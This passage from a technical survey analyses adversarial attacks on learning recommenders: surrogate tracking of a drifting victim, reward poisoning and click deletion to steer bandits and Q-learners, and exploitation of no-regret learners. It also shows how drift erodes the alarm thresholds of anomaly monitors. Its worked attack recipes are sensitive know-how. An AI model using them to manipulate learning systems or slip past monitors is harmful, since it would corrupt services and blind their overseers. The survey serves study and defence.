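The first term on the right is the drift since the last refit, and the second is the fitting error, which they take to be of order $\sqrt{d/W}$ for a surrogate with $d$ parameters. So the expected tracking error is at most the fitting error plus the drift over one refitting interval.

The attacker's forecasts of success can be wrong by at most the tracking error at the altered input. The true success rate will tend to be lower than the forecast, because the attacker searches for inputs with a high predicted success rate and so favours those where the surrogate overestimates success.

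The use of the triangle inequality is sound, but the fitting error term is harder to justify. AdvBandit's surrogate has about 10,000 parameters, so with $W=400$ the term $\sqrt{d/W}$ is about 5, but total variation distance can't exceed 1. The supporting theorem also bounds the KL divergence by a multiple of $\sqrt{d/W}$, so Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation distance of order $(d/W)^{1/4}$, not $\sqrt{d/W}$. The square root is the usual rate when a model has far fewer parameters than observations, which isn't the case here. The surrogate was still useful, so its parameter count is probably a poor measure of how much data it needs.

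The theorem also assumes that some setting of the surrogate's parameters reproduces the victim's policy exactly. A softmax surrogate can't do this for a greedy victim. At the boundary between two recommendations, the victim's probability for one of them jumps from 1 to 0, while the surrogate's probabilities for the two change smoothly and add up to at most 1. On one side of the boundary, the surrogate therefore gives the victim's choice a probability of at most about one half. This makes the worst-case error over contexts at least 0.5, however much data the attacker has. Telikani and Gandomi put this mismatch at about 0.02 in their experiments, so their figure must be an average over contexts.

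### Stale data in the window

Even for a softmax victim, the theorem assumes that all $W$ choices came from the policy at the time of the refit, when in fact they came from $W$ successive policies. The surrogate therefore approximates an average of those policies.

The missing term appears in work on estimating a changing distribution from one sample per time step. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, bounds the error of the frequencies in the last $r$ samples by

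$$\text{a constant}\times\sqrt{\frac{k}{r}}+\Delta_r,$$

where $k$ is the number of possible outcomes and $\Delta_r$ is the largest distance between the current distribution and any of the last $r$. The proof uses the triangle inequality once more, with the average distribution in the window as the intermediate point.

Suppose the recommender's policy moves steadily in one direction by 0.02 every 100 rounds. The average choice in a window of $W$ rounds is about $W/2$ rounds old, so the average policy in the window is about $0.0001W$ away from the current one. For $W=400$ that is 0.04. If the attacker refits every 100 rounds, the drift since the last refit, which the theorem does include, is at most 0.02.

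The total error at the time of a refit then has the form

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt W}+bW,$$

where $a$ measures the noise and $b$ the speed of drift. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

$$W^*=\Big(\frac{a}{2b}\Big)^{2/3}.$$

For $a=1$ and $b=0.0001$, this is about 292 rounds. (Estimating the probabilities of ten equally likely items in a single context, by counting, gives an $a$ of about 1.2.)

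| Window $W$ | Noise | Staleness | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 292 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| 800 | 0.035 | 0.080 | 0.115 |

Any window between about 150 and 530 rounds gives an error within 10% of the minimum, so the attacker doesn't need to find the best window exactly. The minimum error grows with the cube root of the drift rate $b$. If the policy drifts eight times as fast, the error only doubles, provided the attacker cuts the window to a quarter of its length.

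If $a$ were $\sqrt d$ instead, the best window for a model with 10,000 parameters would be about 6,300 rounds, longer than the whole run. The theorem therefore can't explain why a window of 400 worked best in the experiments.

A fixed window also suits only one speed of drift. If the victim settles like a running average, $b$ falls in proportion to $1/t$. If $b$ is 0.0001 at round 1,000, it is 0.00002 at round 5,000, and the best window has grown from 292 to about 855. For an agent like R2D2, policies 100 updates apart differ little more than policies 20 updates apart, so lengthening the window beyond 20 updates adds little staleness and still reduces the noise. However, the surrogate describes the victim's average recent behaviour rather than its latest policy.

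### Can an attacker find the window without knowing the drift?

Learning theorists have known about this trade-off since the 1990s, but the standard solutions required a known limit on the drift. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removed this requirement. Its algorithm starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares the estimate from the last $r$ observations with the one from the last $2r$. If they differ by more than noise can explain, the distribution must have changed, and the algorithm stops at $r$. It never estimates the drift itself, which is often impossible with one observation per distribution.

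The result is as good as the best window chosen with knowledge of the drift, up to constants and very slowly growing factors. Mazzetto extends the method to distributions with an unknown or changing set of outcomes, using the fact that noise is lower when a few outcomes have most of the probability. Mazzetto also recalls a lower bound under which no method can beat the best window by more than a constant factor in the worst case, for a given number of outcomes and given limits on the drift.

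Both papers assume independent observations, but each choice a recommender makes affects what it learns and so what it chooses later. The proof also multiplies the noise term by 21, which makes the guarantee weak for a run of only 5,000 rounds. AdvBandit uses a fixed window, so it is untested whether an adaptive window would track a learning victim better.

### Variation budgets in non-stationary bandits

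A bandit learner whose rewards change over time faces the same trade-off. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, describe it as a tension between remembering and forgetting. They limit the total change in expected rewards by a *variation budget* $V_T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\big|\mu_t^k-\mu_{t+1}^k\big|\le V_T,$$

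where $\mu_t^k$ is the expected reward of action $k$ at round $t$. The rewards may change gradually or in jumps, as long as the changes add up to no more than $V_T$.

Their learner runs EXP3 and restarts it after every batch of rounds, discarding everything it has learned. The best batch length grows as $(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, which equals $b^{-2/3}$, where $b=V_T/T$ is the average change per round. The formula for $W^*$ has the same power of $b$. Regret is of order $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for $K$ actions, so regret per round grows with the cube root of $b$, as the attacker's error does.

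Besbes and colleagues prove that no learner can do better, except by a factor that grows slowly with the number of actions. In their hard case, one randomly chosen action is better than the others during each batch, by about one over the square root of the batch length. This advantage is too small to find reliably before the batch ends. A new action is then drawn for the next batch, so the learner can't use what it found out in the last one. In simulations with two actions and a fixed budget of 3, regret grew as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$.

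The attacker's task is easier than this learner's in one respect, because the learner gives up reward when it tries actions to find out about them, while the attacker can watch the victim's choices without giving up any. With $V_T=0.5$ over 5,000 rounds, $b$ is again 0.0001, but the recommended batch for ten actions is about 1,300 rounds.

If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret, because the learner never catches up. The same is true of an attacker who tracks a steadily moving policy with a fixed window, since every attack has roughly the same error. Telikani and Gandomi reach a more favourable conclusion because they sum $n$ fitting errors of order $\sqrt{d/W}$ and get $\sqrt n\cdot\sqrt{d/W}$, but $n$ equal errors add up to $n\sqrt{d/W}$. For 200 attacks, their total is too small by a factor of about 14.

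### Windows and sudden changes

A learner can forget old data without restarting. *Hedging the Drift* (2019) uses a sliding window, because old observations become obsolete faster when the environment changes more. Another method, discounting, keeps all the data but gives old observations less weight. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that restarts, sliding windows and discounting all achieve the slowest possible growth of regret under a variation budget.

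The choice matters more when changes are rare and sudden. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that when rewards change at most once, a standard sliding-window learner can't achieve the best rate with any window. A short window keeps discarding useful data even if nothing changes, and a long one retains misleading data after the change.

An attacker faces this problem when a recommender gets new weights at each release. A hundred rounds after a release, a window of the last 400 choices still contains 300 made by the old version. In a context where the two versions never agree, the average policy in the window is 0.75 away from the current one. If the attacker noticed the release and kept only the 100 new choices, the estimate would have no staleness, and its noise would be only 0.1 with $a=1$.

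When the variation budget is unknown, tuning the window during the run can lead to much lower regret than keeping it fixed, as it did in a simulation in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018).

### Modelling how the victim learns

An attacker could also keep the old data and model how the victim's policy changed while it was producing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) takes this approach with an observer who sees only states and actions. The observer assumes that the agent improves its policy by small gradient steps of a known size, and infers the agent's rewards from how its choices change. This assumption is hard to meet for a recommender, because an outsider seldom knows its update rule, let alone its step size.

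*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes less about the learner. It considers learners whose average regret goes to zero and learners that converge to an optimal softmax policy, and proves that an observer can recover the rewards in some of these settings but that such guarantees are impossible in others. Even a perfect estimate of the rewards would not give an attacker the current policy, because a learner that is still exploring doesn't yet act on the true rewards.

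*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) compares the approaches on seven kinds of agent. For six of them, fitting a single fixed policy to all the data gave errors of 0.022 to 0.027. Splitting the data into five periods and fitting each separately raised the errors to between 0.038 and 0.050, and fitting every round separately raised them to 0.35 or more. For gradual learners in these tests, discarding data therefore increased the error more than using old data did. For the seventh, a "stepping" agent whose behaviour changes in a jump, five periods did slightly better than one (0.057 against 0.064), and a method that modelled how behaviour evolves reduced the error to 0.029.

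### AdvBandit with different windows and intervals

Telikani and Gandomi tested seven combinations of window and refitting interval on Yelp and on the MovieLens film ratings, with 5,000 rounds and 200 attacks. They report the victim's total regret, averaged over ten runs.

| Refit every | Window $W$ | Regret, Yelp | Regret, MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rounds | 50 | 453 | 425 |
| 50 rounds | 100 | 513 | 529 |
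| 50 rounds | 400 | 742 | 699 |
| 100 rounds | 200 | 553 | 589 |
| 100 rounds | 400 | 684 | 718 |
| 200 rounds | 400 | 615 | 618 |
| 200 rounds | 800 | 505 | 494 |

On Yelp, regret rose from 453 at $W=50$ to 684 at $W=400$ and fell to 505 at $W=800$, as the trade-off predicts, but the three runs also had different refitting intervals. With refits every 200 rounds, doubling the window from 400 to 800 lowered regret from 615 to 505. So about 110 points of the 179-point drop from 684 to 505 came with the longer window, and the other 69 came with the longer refitting interval.

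More frequent refitting helped on Yelp, where refitting every 50, 100 and 200 rounds gave regret of 742, 684 and 615 with a window of $W=400$. On MovieLens, an interval of 100 did slightly better than 50. Similar figures elsewhere in the paper have margins of about 50 either way, so the differences between 50 and 100 rounds may be due to chance. Telikani and Gandomi recommend a window four times the interval, but the highest regret on Yelp came from a window eight times the interval, and one of the worst results, with $W=800$, used the recommended ratio.

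These results don't establish that drift is the reason. Telikani and Gandomi never measured $D_\tau$, attacked a frozen victim, or tried a surrogate that was never refitted. Refitting could help even against a frozen victim, because an attacker who starts at round 100 can fit the first surrogate to only 100 choices, but later ones to 400. A longer window could also hurt for reasons other than staleness. Each refit takes 500 training steps, so doubling the window halves the number of passes through the data. Repeating the seven runs on a frozen victim would show how much of the pattern remains without drift.

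The paper's "tracking error" is the distance between the surrogate's estimated rewards and the true rewards. The true rewards don't change as the victim learns, so this error doesn't measure how well the surrogate follows the victim's policy. The reported KL divergence doesn't fit the staleness explanation. With refits every 200 rounds, the divergence was lower for $W=800$ than for $W=400$ on both datasets, although the attack did worse with $W=800$.

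### Five victims

Telikani and Gandomi use their drift bounds to calculate how often an attacker has to refit against each victim to keep the tracking error of order $T^{-1/4}$, which is about 0.12 for 5,000 rounds. The table lists their limits and the share of attacks that succeeded on Yelp.

| Victim | Successful attacks | Longest interval, as stated | Rounds, if the constant is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
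| NeuralUCB | 78.8% | order $\sqrt T$ | 71 |
| NeuralLinUCB | 76.6% | order $T^{1/3}$ | 17 |
| NeuralTS | 66.0% | order $\sqrt T$ | 71 |
| RobustBandit | 58.2% | order $T^{1/4}$ | 8 |
| R-NeuralUCB | 53.4% | order $\sqrt T$ | 71 |

They claim that their interval of 100 satisfies all these limits because it lies between 8.4 and 70.7. But 100 is above both numbers, and both are upper limits, so the interval would have to be below 8.4 to satisfy them all. Larger constants could raise the limits enough to allow 100, but the paper doesn't calculate the constants.

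The limit of 71 rounds follows from the stated drift rate $\sqrt{\tau/t}$ only at the end of the run. At round 1,000, the same calculation gives 14. The table's limit of 17 rounds for NeuralLinUCB doesn't follow from its drift rate of $\tau/t$, which at the end of the run stays below $T^{-1/4}$ for intervals up to $T^{3/4}$, or about 595 rounds. The fitting error is also an obstacle, because with $W=400$, $\sqrt{d/W}$ is below 0.12 only for a surrogate with five parameters or fewer.

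The success rates don't follow the drift rates. Telikani and Gandomi attribute the lower success against RobustBandit partly to its faster drift, but attacks succeeded even less often against R-NeuralUCB, which has the same stated drift rate as NeuralUCB, the easiest to attack. A simpler explanation is that R-NeuralUCB and RobustBandit both have defences against corrupted data.

Telikani and Gandomi argue that random choice itself protects NeuralTS, the Thompson sampler, because an altered context doesn't reliably produce the same action. This is plausible. If the sampler takes the target item with probability 0.7 at the altered input, even an attacker with a perfect surrogate will fail there 30% of the time. But a Thompson sampler with frozen beliefs would have the same advantage, so the result isn't evidence about drift. Random choices can also help the attacker learn, because their frequencies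 indicate how close the other items come to being chosen, while a greedy victim's choices reveal only its top-ranked item.

### Regret that the attacks cannot explain

Several tables in the paper report results for nominally the same setting (Yelp, R-NeuralUCB, 5,000 rounds and 200 attacks), but the victim's regret is 393 in one and 573, 616, 673 and 684 in others. This range is wider than the gap between the best and worst windows in the table above. The success rates also vary, with R-NeuralUCB at 53% in one place and 42% in most others, and NeuralUCB at 79% in one place and 58% in another.

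The regret is also too large to come from the attacked rounds alone. In each round, one item has a reward of 1 and the others 0, so a round can add at most 1 to the regret, and the 200 attacked rounds at most 200. At least 484 of the 684 points at $W=400$ must therefore come from rounds without an attack. Even the gap of 289 between the best and worst results on Yelp is more than the attacked rounds could add.

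When Telikani and Gandomi attacked every round, they reported a success rate of 51% and a regret of 721, which is low for that success rate. If each success had made the victim take a worthless item, succeeding in 51% of 5,000 rounds would have produced a regret of about 2,550.

Some of the regret in the rounds without an attack comes from ordinary learning. The rest could come indirectly from the attacks, because the victim keeps learning from the false contexts after each attack ends. Total regret includes both this lasting damage and the immediate effect of a well-aimed alteration, but only the immediate effect depends on how closely the surrogate tracks the victim's current policy.

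## Attacks that steer what the victim learns

An attacker who wants a recommender to show one particular film can falsify the feedback it learns from, so that its own updates lead it to show the film. The attacker doesn't have to find a weakness in the current policy. Because the attack works by causing drift, a policy that never updates would be immune. Freezing the weights isn't always enough, though, because some agents learn from a record of past rewards in their context. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers such agents when an attacker can corrupt a share of those rewards.

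### Deleting clicks

Suppose users click on film A in 60% of showings and on film B in 40%. An attacker wants the recommender, which runs UCB1, to show B. If the attacker deletes two out of every three clicks on A, A's click rate appears to be 20%, which is 0.2 below B's. As in the earlier example with a gap of 0.2, UCB1 then shows the film with the lower rate, here A, only about 250 times in 5,000 rounds, and shows B about 4,750 times. The showings of A bring about 150 clicks, of which the attacker deletes about 100.

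Fake clicks on B would also work, but they would take far more effort. To give B the same lead, the attacker has to raise its apparent click rate to 80%, which takes about 1,900 fake clicks over 4,750 showings.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) explain the difference in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. A successful attack makes the learner choose the target action in nearly every round, so an attacker who falsifies the target's rewards must do so nearly every round. Falsifying the other actions' rewards requires intervening only when the learner tries those actions, and a good learner tries actions that look inferior only about $\ln T$ times in $T$ rounds. In the example, a run of 50,000 rounds would take about 180 deletions, less than twice as many as a run of 5,000.

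Deleting a larger share of the clicks on A can require fewer deletions in total. If the attacker deletes every click on A, the recommender shows A only about 80 times in 5,000 rounds, so there are only about 50 clicks to delete.

These figures assume that the attacker knows the true click rates, but Jun and colleagues designed attacks that don't need them. The attacker sees each choice and its reward before the learner receives the reward, and keeps a running average for every action. Whenever the learner tries a non-target action, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that action's average below the target's, with a safety margin for sampling error. In one simulation, the learner usually took the action with the best average and explored at random less and less often. Under attack, it chose the worse of two actions in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.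 A UCB learner chose the worse action in all but two of ten million rounds. Jun and colleagues set no limit on how far a single reward could fall, so one extreme value could keep the learner from choosing an action again for a very long time. A click reward can't fall below zero, so film A still gets its 80 showings.

Timing also matters, because a learner that settles becomes hard to redirect late in its run, while one that keeps adapting stays easy to redirect. Suppose the attacker arrives after the recommender has shown A 4,750 times, with an average of 0.6 clicks per showing. If the recommender uses a running average, the attacker must delete every new click for another 2,375 showings, or 1,425 clicks, to bring the average down to 0.4. With a constant step size of 0.01, about 40 showings and 24 deletions are enough.

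### Why low regret helps the attacker

The same reasoning applies to any learner with low regret. In a bandit, if the target action is best by a margin of $\varepsilon$ in the falsified environment, every other choice loses the learner at least $\varepsilon$ of apparent reward. Its regret in that environment, $R_T$, therefore limits how often it can deviate:

$$\text{number of deviations}\le\frac{R_T}{\varepsilon}.$$

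In the example with 250 showings of film A and a margin of 0.2, the apparent regret is 50. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, prove a version for tasks with many states, with extra terms for how often the learner visits each state and how that state affects later rewards. The attacker has to know the true environment but not the learner's algorithm, as long as the algorithm has low regret. The lower the regret, the more closely the learner follows the attacker's policy.

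How much tampering the attack needs over time depends on which feedback the attacker changes. If the attacker leaves the rewards and consequences of the target actions unchanged, the average amount of tampering per round goes to zero, because the learner takes other actions less and less often. If the attacker also alters the feedback for the target actions, it has to keep tampering in every round, even when the learner takes those actions.

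Rakhsha and colleagues simulated both kinds of attack on a learner in an environment with four states and two actions. Both made the learner follow the target policy, but the average amount of tampering per step shrank toward zero only when the attacks left the target actions alone. The unrestricted attacks could look less demanding beforehand because they needed a smaller total change to the table of rewards, but the learner kept returning to the altered entries, and the attacker had to tamper with the reward each time.

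An attacker can also change where actions lead, sending the learner towards the state with the worst prospects whenever it departs from the target policy. This can't always work, because if every state gives the same reward, for example, the attacker has no worse state to use. In the simulations, attacks on transitions became impossible once the required margin exceeded 0.85, while attacks on rewards could always produce the margin. In an extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Rakhsha and colleagues found that changing rewards and transitions together took less manipulation than changing either alone. They also extended the theory to learners that discount future rewards, including Q-learning.

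### When no cheap attack exists

The click example estimates each film's reward separately. Many recommenders estimate rewards from features that films share, so the attacker can't change one estimate without changing others. Suppose the recommender describes each film by a single number, its share of action scenes, and multiplies it by a learned weight to estimate the reward. Film A scores 1 and film B scores 0.5. With a weight of 0.6, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.3. If the attacker leaves B's rewards alone, they still fit a weight of 0.6, which keeps A ahead. B moves ahead only if the weight is negative, so the attacker must make B's rewards look negative every time the recommender shows it.

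Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turn this into a general test for *linear MDPs*, in which rewards and transitions are linear in the features. The test searches for false reward weights that leave the target actions' rewards unchanged and give those actions the largest possible lead. If the lead is positive, an attacker can steer any low-regret learner with a total amount of poisoning that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise, the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no defences. So some recommenders may be safe because of the features they use to describe films, rather than because of how they learn.

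Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also fitted linear models to nonlinear environments. Attacks were markedly harder in the environments the test classed as robust. However, the proof covers only the linear model, not the environment it approximates.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

How fast can an attacker impose a policy? Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study this for Q-learning when the attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$. The learner keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, and after each step it updates the entry for the action it took:

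$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\delta+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the reward, $\alpha$ the step size and $\gamma$ the discount on future rewards. In a *non-adaptive* attack, $\delta$ depends only on the state, the action and the next state, so the attacker can write down all the changes in advance. In an *adaptive* attack, it also depends on the learner's current table. Zhang and colleagues measure an attack by the expected number of rounds in which the learner's preferred actions differ from the target policy, and call it feasible if that number is finite.

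An attack that changes rewards too little can't succeed. Changing every reward by at most $\Delta$ eventually changes a value by at most $\Delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, so it can close a gap between two actions' values of at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Let $g$ be the largest amount by which a target action's value falls below the best action's. The attack must fail if $\Delta<(1-\gamma)g/2$, and a non-adaptive attack is sure to be feasible if $\Delta>(1+\gamma)g/2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the second threshold is 19 times the first. In an example with a chain of five states, the thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132. Attacks also worked there with $\Delta=0.1$, so the upper threshold isn't tight.

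In the chain, the agent gets a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wants the agent to go right in every state except the leftmost, where it should keep walking into the wall. The agent can learn to do that only by visiting the leftmost state, but the rest of the target policy leads it away. Suppose the agent already goes right in every other state, takes a random action 10% of the time, and starts next to the goal. It then moves left with probability 0.05 per step. On average, it takes 20 steps to get one state to the left, another 400 to reach the next state, and another 7,620 to reach the one after that. Each further state takes about 19 times as long as the last.

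An adaptive attacker avoids the wait by first rewarding the agent for going left. Once the agent has learned to walk into the wall, the attacker teaches it to go right in the other states. At each step, the attacker reads the table and changes the reward just enough to put the chosen action ahead of its rivals or behind them. For $k$ target states, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds off target is at most

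$$k\,\frac{|S||A|H}{1-\epsilon}+\frac{|A|}{1-\epsilon}\Big(\frac{|A|}{\epsilon}\Big)^{k}D,$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the longest episode, $\epsilon$ is the rate of random exploration, and $D$ is the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. In grid-like environments with few target states and episodes that aren't too long, this grows only polynomially with the number of states. It grows exponentially with the number of target states, however. With two actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20. The proof also requires a $\Delta$ so large that it never restricts the attacker.

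The abstract's claim that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps" is stronger than what the theorem proves. The theorem gives an upper bound on how long one such attack takes, and this bound can be exponential in the number of states. The chain shows how an exponential wait can arise, but it doesn't rule out a fast non-adaptive attack in other environments.

In the experiments on the five-state chain, a non-adaptive attack left the agent off target for 9,430 of 100,000 steps, and an adaptive one for 30. The comparison is unequal because the non-adaptive attack could change rewards by at most 0.2, while the adaptive one could change them by up to 1, ten times the normal penalty for a move. In a fairer test, on chains of 3 to 12 states, both kinds of attack had a limit of 2. As the chains got longer, the time needed grew roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack and linearly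 for the adaptive ones. With a limit of 0.1 on the five-state chain, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. The agents also had a constant step size of 0.9, so one false reward could overwrite most of an estimate, whereas the thresholds assume step sizes that shrink over time.

Most of the adaptive attacker's advantage in the chain comes from leading the agent to states it would otherwise rarely visit. An attacker doesn't have this advantage against a contextual bandit, but reading the recommender's estimates would still help the attacker avoid changing rewards more than necessary.

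### Exploiting a learner without false feedback

An opponent who knows how a learner updates can sometimes exploit it using only genuine rewards. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) constructs a game in which an opponent picks a row and the learner picks a column. In each cell of this version, the opponent's payoff comes first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
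|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the learner always picks the column that would have earned it the most so far. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds, after which the learner's totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so the learner is playing Left. The opponent then plays Bottom for another 500 rounds. Left loses its lead after 50 of these rounds, and the learner moves to Right, where the opponent earns 2 per round. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but it starts from −500 and catches up only at the end. The opponent collects about 900 in total.

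If the opponent instead commits to a fixed mix of rows and the learner replies as well as it can, the opponent gets at most 0. This benchmark is called the *Stackelberg value*. The learner's regret, the usual measure of its performance, is 0 because its total payoff is 0 and no single column would have earned it more over the 1,000 rounds.

Deng and colleagues prove that the same kind of plan works against every *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely takes an action whose total reward so far is well below the best action's. EXP3 and other exponential-weights algorithms are mean-based. The opponent doesn't have to watch the learner, because the running totals determine what the learner will do next and the opponent can work them out in advance. Finding the best plan is a control problem in which the opponent steers the totals from one region to another. They leave its solution open.

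A learner can avoid this exploitation by meeting a stricter standard, low *swap regret*. Swap regret measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. In the example, playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned the learner 450 more. Deng and colleagues show that no opponent can keep getting more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret per round goes to zero. The same holds for every no-regret learner if it has only two actions, or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows conversely that any learner without low swap regret is exploitable in some game.

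Protection from low swap regret can take a long time to arrive. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a game in which the wrong action lowers the learner's payoff by only a small amount $\epsilon$ per round but gives the opponent a payoff of 1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the opponent can get 1 per round for as long as the learner's average swap regret is 0.01. In games with private information or several moves, even low swap regret may not be enough to protect the learner.

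### Predictable and unpredictable drift

An attacker who can't foresee a learner's drift must refit a surrogate or accept more failures, but if the drift follows predictably from feedback, the attacker can plan around it or cause it. The same learner can show both kinds of drift. For example, an unannounced release may break an attack tuned to the previous version, even though both versions learn from false clicks in the same way.

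Choosing at random keeps an opponent from foreseeing a learner's next action, but it doesn't make the learner's drift unpredictable. Hartline shows that an opponent who can foresee a deterministic learner's next action can always give that action a payoff of 0 and all the others 1, which causes regret of at least one half per round. An exponential-weights learner avoids this by choosing at random, but its probabilities still follow from its running payoff totals, so playing Top and then Bottom works against it.

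Unpredictable drift does not protect a learner from false feedback if the learner still has low regret. Rakhsha and colleagues' limit on deviations from the target policy depends only on regret, so it holds however erratically the learner reaches that policy. Adding randomness to the updates may make a surrogate less accurate without making the learner harder to steer. To resist steering, the learner has to give suspicious feedback less influence.

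### What robustness costs

Theoretical work on robust learning usually limits the attacker to a budget $C$, the total amount by which it may change the rewards, and bounds how fast regret grows with $C$. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reports that the bound of Lykouris and colleagues (2018) for $K$ actions multiplied $KC$ by $\sum 1/\Delta_a$, where $\Delta_a$ is how far action $a$ falls short of the best. A 2019 bound improves on this by adding the two terms instead. With ten actions, nine gaps of 0.2 and a budget of 100, the first bound is 45,000 and the second is 1,045, ignoring logarithmic factors, so only the second is informative over 5,000 rounds.

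For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, the best achievable regret is of order

$$d\sqrt T+dC.$$

In the click example, the films count as two separate features and the attacker changes 100 clicks. With $T=5{,}000$, the formula gives a loss of about 340, ignoring constants and logarithms. The UCB1 learner lost about 950, because it showed the worse film 4,750 times at a loss of 0.2 each. The difference grows with the length of the run. To keep a robust learner on the wrong film, the attacker needs a budget proportional to the number of rounds, while a logarithmic budget is enough against UCB1.

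The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With 20 features and the same budget, the formula gives 3,400 out of a possible 5,000, and it provides no useful limit once the budget passes about 180. Better algorithms can't remove this dependence on the number of features. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) recalls a proof that any learner can be made to lose an amount of order $dC$.

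Di and Gu extend the guarantee to rewards that an adversary chooses afresh each round. In this setting, the way learners usually estimate rewards makes them easier to attack. Learners such as EXP3 divide each reward by the probability of the chosen action, so an attacker who sees the action before changing the reward can wait for one with probability 0.01, where changing the reward by 1 changes the estimate by 100. Di and Gu's algorithm uses estimates whose sensitivity to such changes doesn't depend on the action's probability. For general sets of actions, however, it has to consider a number of actions that grows exponentially with $d$, which makes it impractical.

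Other robust learners give less weight to observations they are more uncertain about, so a single reward in an unfamiliar case can't move the estimates far. This also reduces the influence of uncorrupted rewards in such cases. Most guarantees for contextual bandits with linear rewards also rely on the assumption that extreme rewards are very rare, which *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) relaxes.

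Di and Gu's learner needs the budget in advance. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer sets the budget too low, and setting it too high makes the guarantee allow for losses from an attack that may never come. The RobustBandit of Ding and colleagues uses a guessed budget instead, but the part of its regret bound that depends on corruption also grows with a power of $T$. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers nonlinear learners and measures corruption by the number of corrupted rounds, $C$, instead of the total change. Its bound grows with $\sqrt{TC}$, so the same number of corrupted rounds can do more damage in a longer run, and its exploration setting again depends on $C$.

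These guarantees all limit total regret, but they don't necessarily limit drift. Suppose an attacker targets a single user who accounts for one round in 10,000. Over 50,000 rounds that user appears about five times, so even if every recommendation to them is wrong, regret rises by at most about 5. A learner can therefore meet its robustness guarantee while the attacker controls every recommendation that user sees.

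## Monitors and tests calibrated on an earlier policy

Suppose an engineer sets an alarm for unusual recommendations at round 1,000, with a threshold that ordinary behaviour exceeds in 1% of rounds. By round 2,000, the policy has drifted by 0.05, while the mix of users has stayed the same. The probability of any event, including the alarm sounding, has therefore changed by at most 0.05, so up to 6% of ordinary rounds may now set it off. In general, if the mix of users stays the same, drift of $D$ can raise a false-alarm rate of $f$ to at most $f+D$.

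The same argument applies to missed attacks. If the monitor missed 5% of attacks at round 1,000 and the policy has since moved by 0.05 at the altered inputs, the monitor may now miss up to 10%. False alarms come from ordinary users, so the average drift over those users bounds the increase, but bounding missed attacks requires measuring the drift at the altered inputs, which ordinary traffic may hardly reveal.

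In a run of 5,000 rounds with 200 attacks, a monitor with the original rates would detect 190 attacks and raise 48 false alarms, so 80% of its alarms would be genuine. In the worst case after the drift, it would detect 180 attacks and raise 288 false alarms, so only 38% would be genuine. An engineer who checks each alarm by hand might well stop checking.

A monitor that evaluates runs of 20 actions keeps almost no guarantee on its false-alarm rate, because small differences compound over the run. If the policy drifts by 0.05 per action, the distance between whole runs can reach 0.64, so a false-alarm rate of 1% can rise to 65%. For a softmax policy whose scores have shifted by at most 0.1 at temperature 1, the distance is at most 0.22, and the false-alarm rate stays below 23%.

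### Conformal prediction under drift

*Conformal prediction* sets thresholds from past data without assuming that the data follow any particular distribution. For example, a monitor might score how unusual the recommendation was in each of 999 past rounds and set its alarm threshold at the 990th smallest score. If the new round is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 rounds is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold.

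Statisticians mostly use the method to put intervals around a model's predictions, and they set the width from the model's past errors. The *coverage* is the probability that the interval contains the true value. A value outside the interval corresponds to an alarm, so 90% coverage means an alarm rate of 10%.

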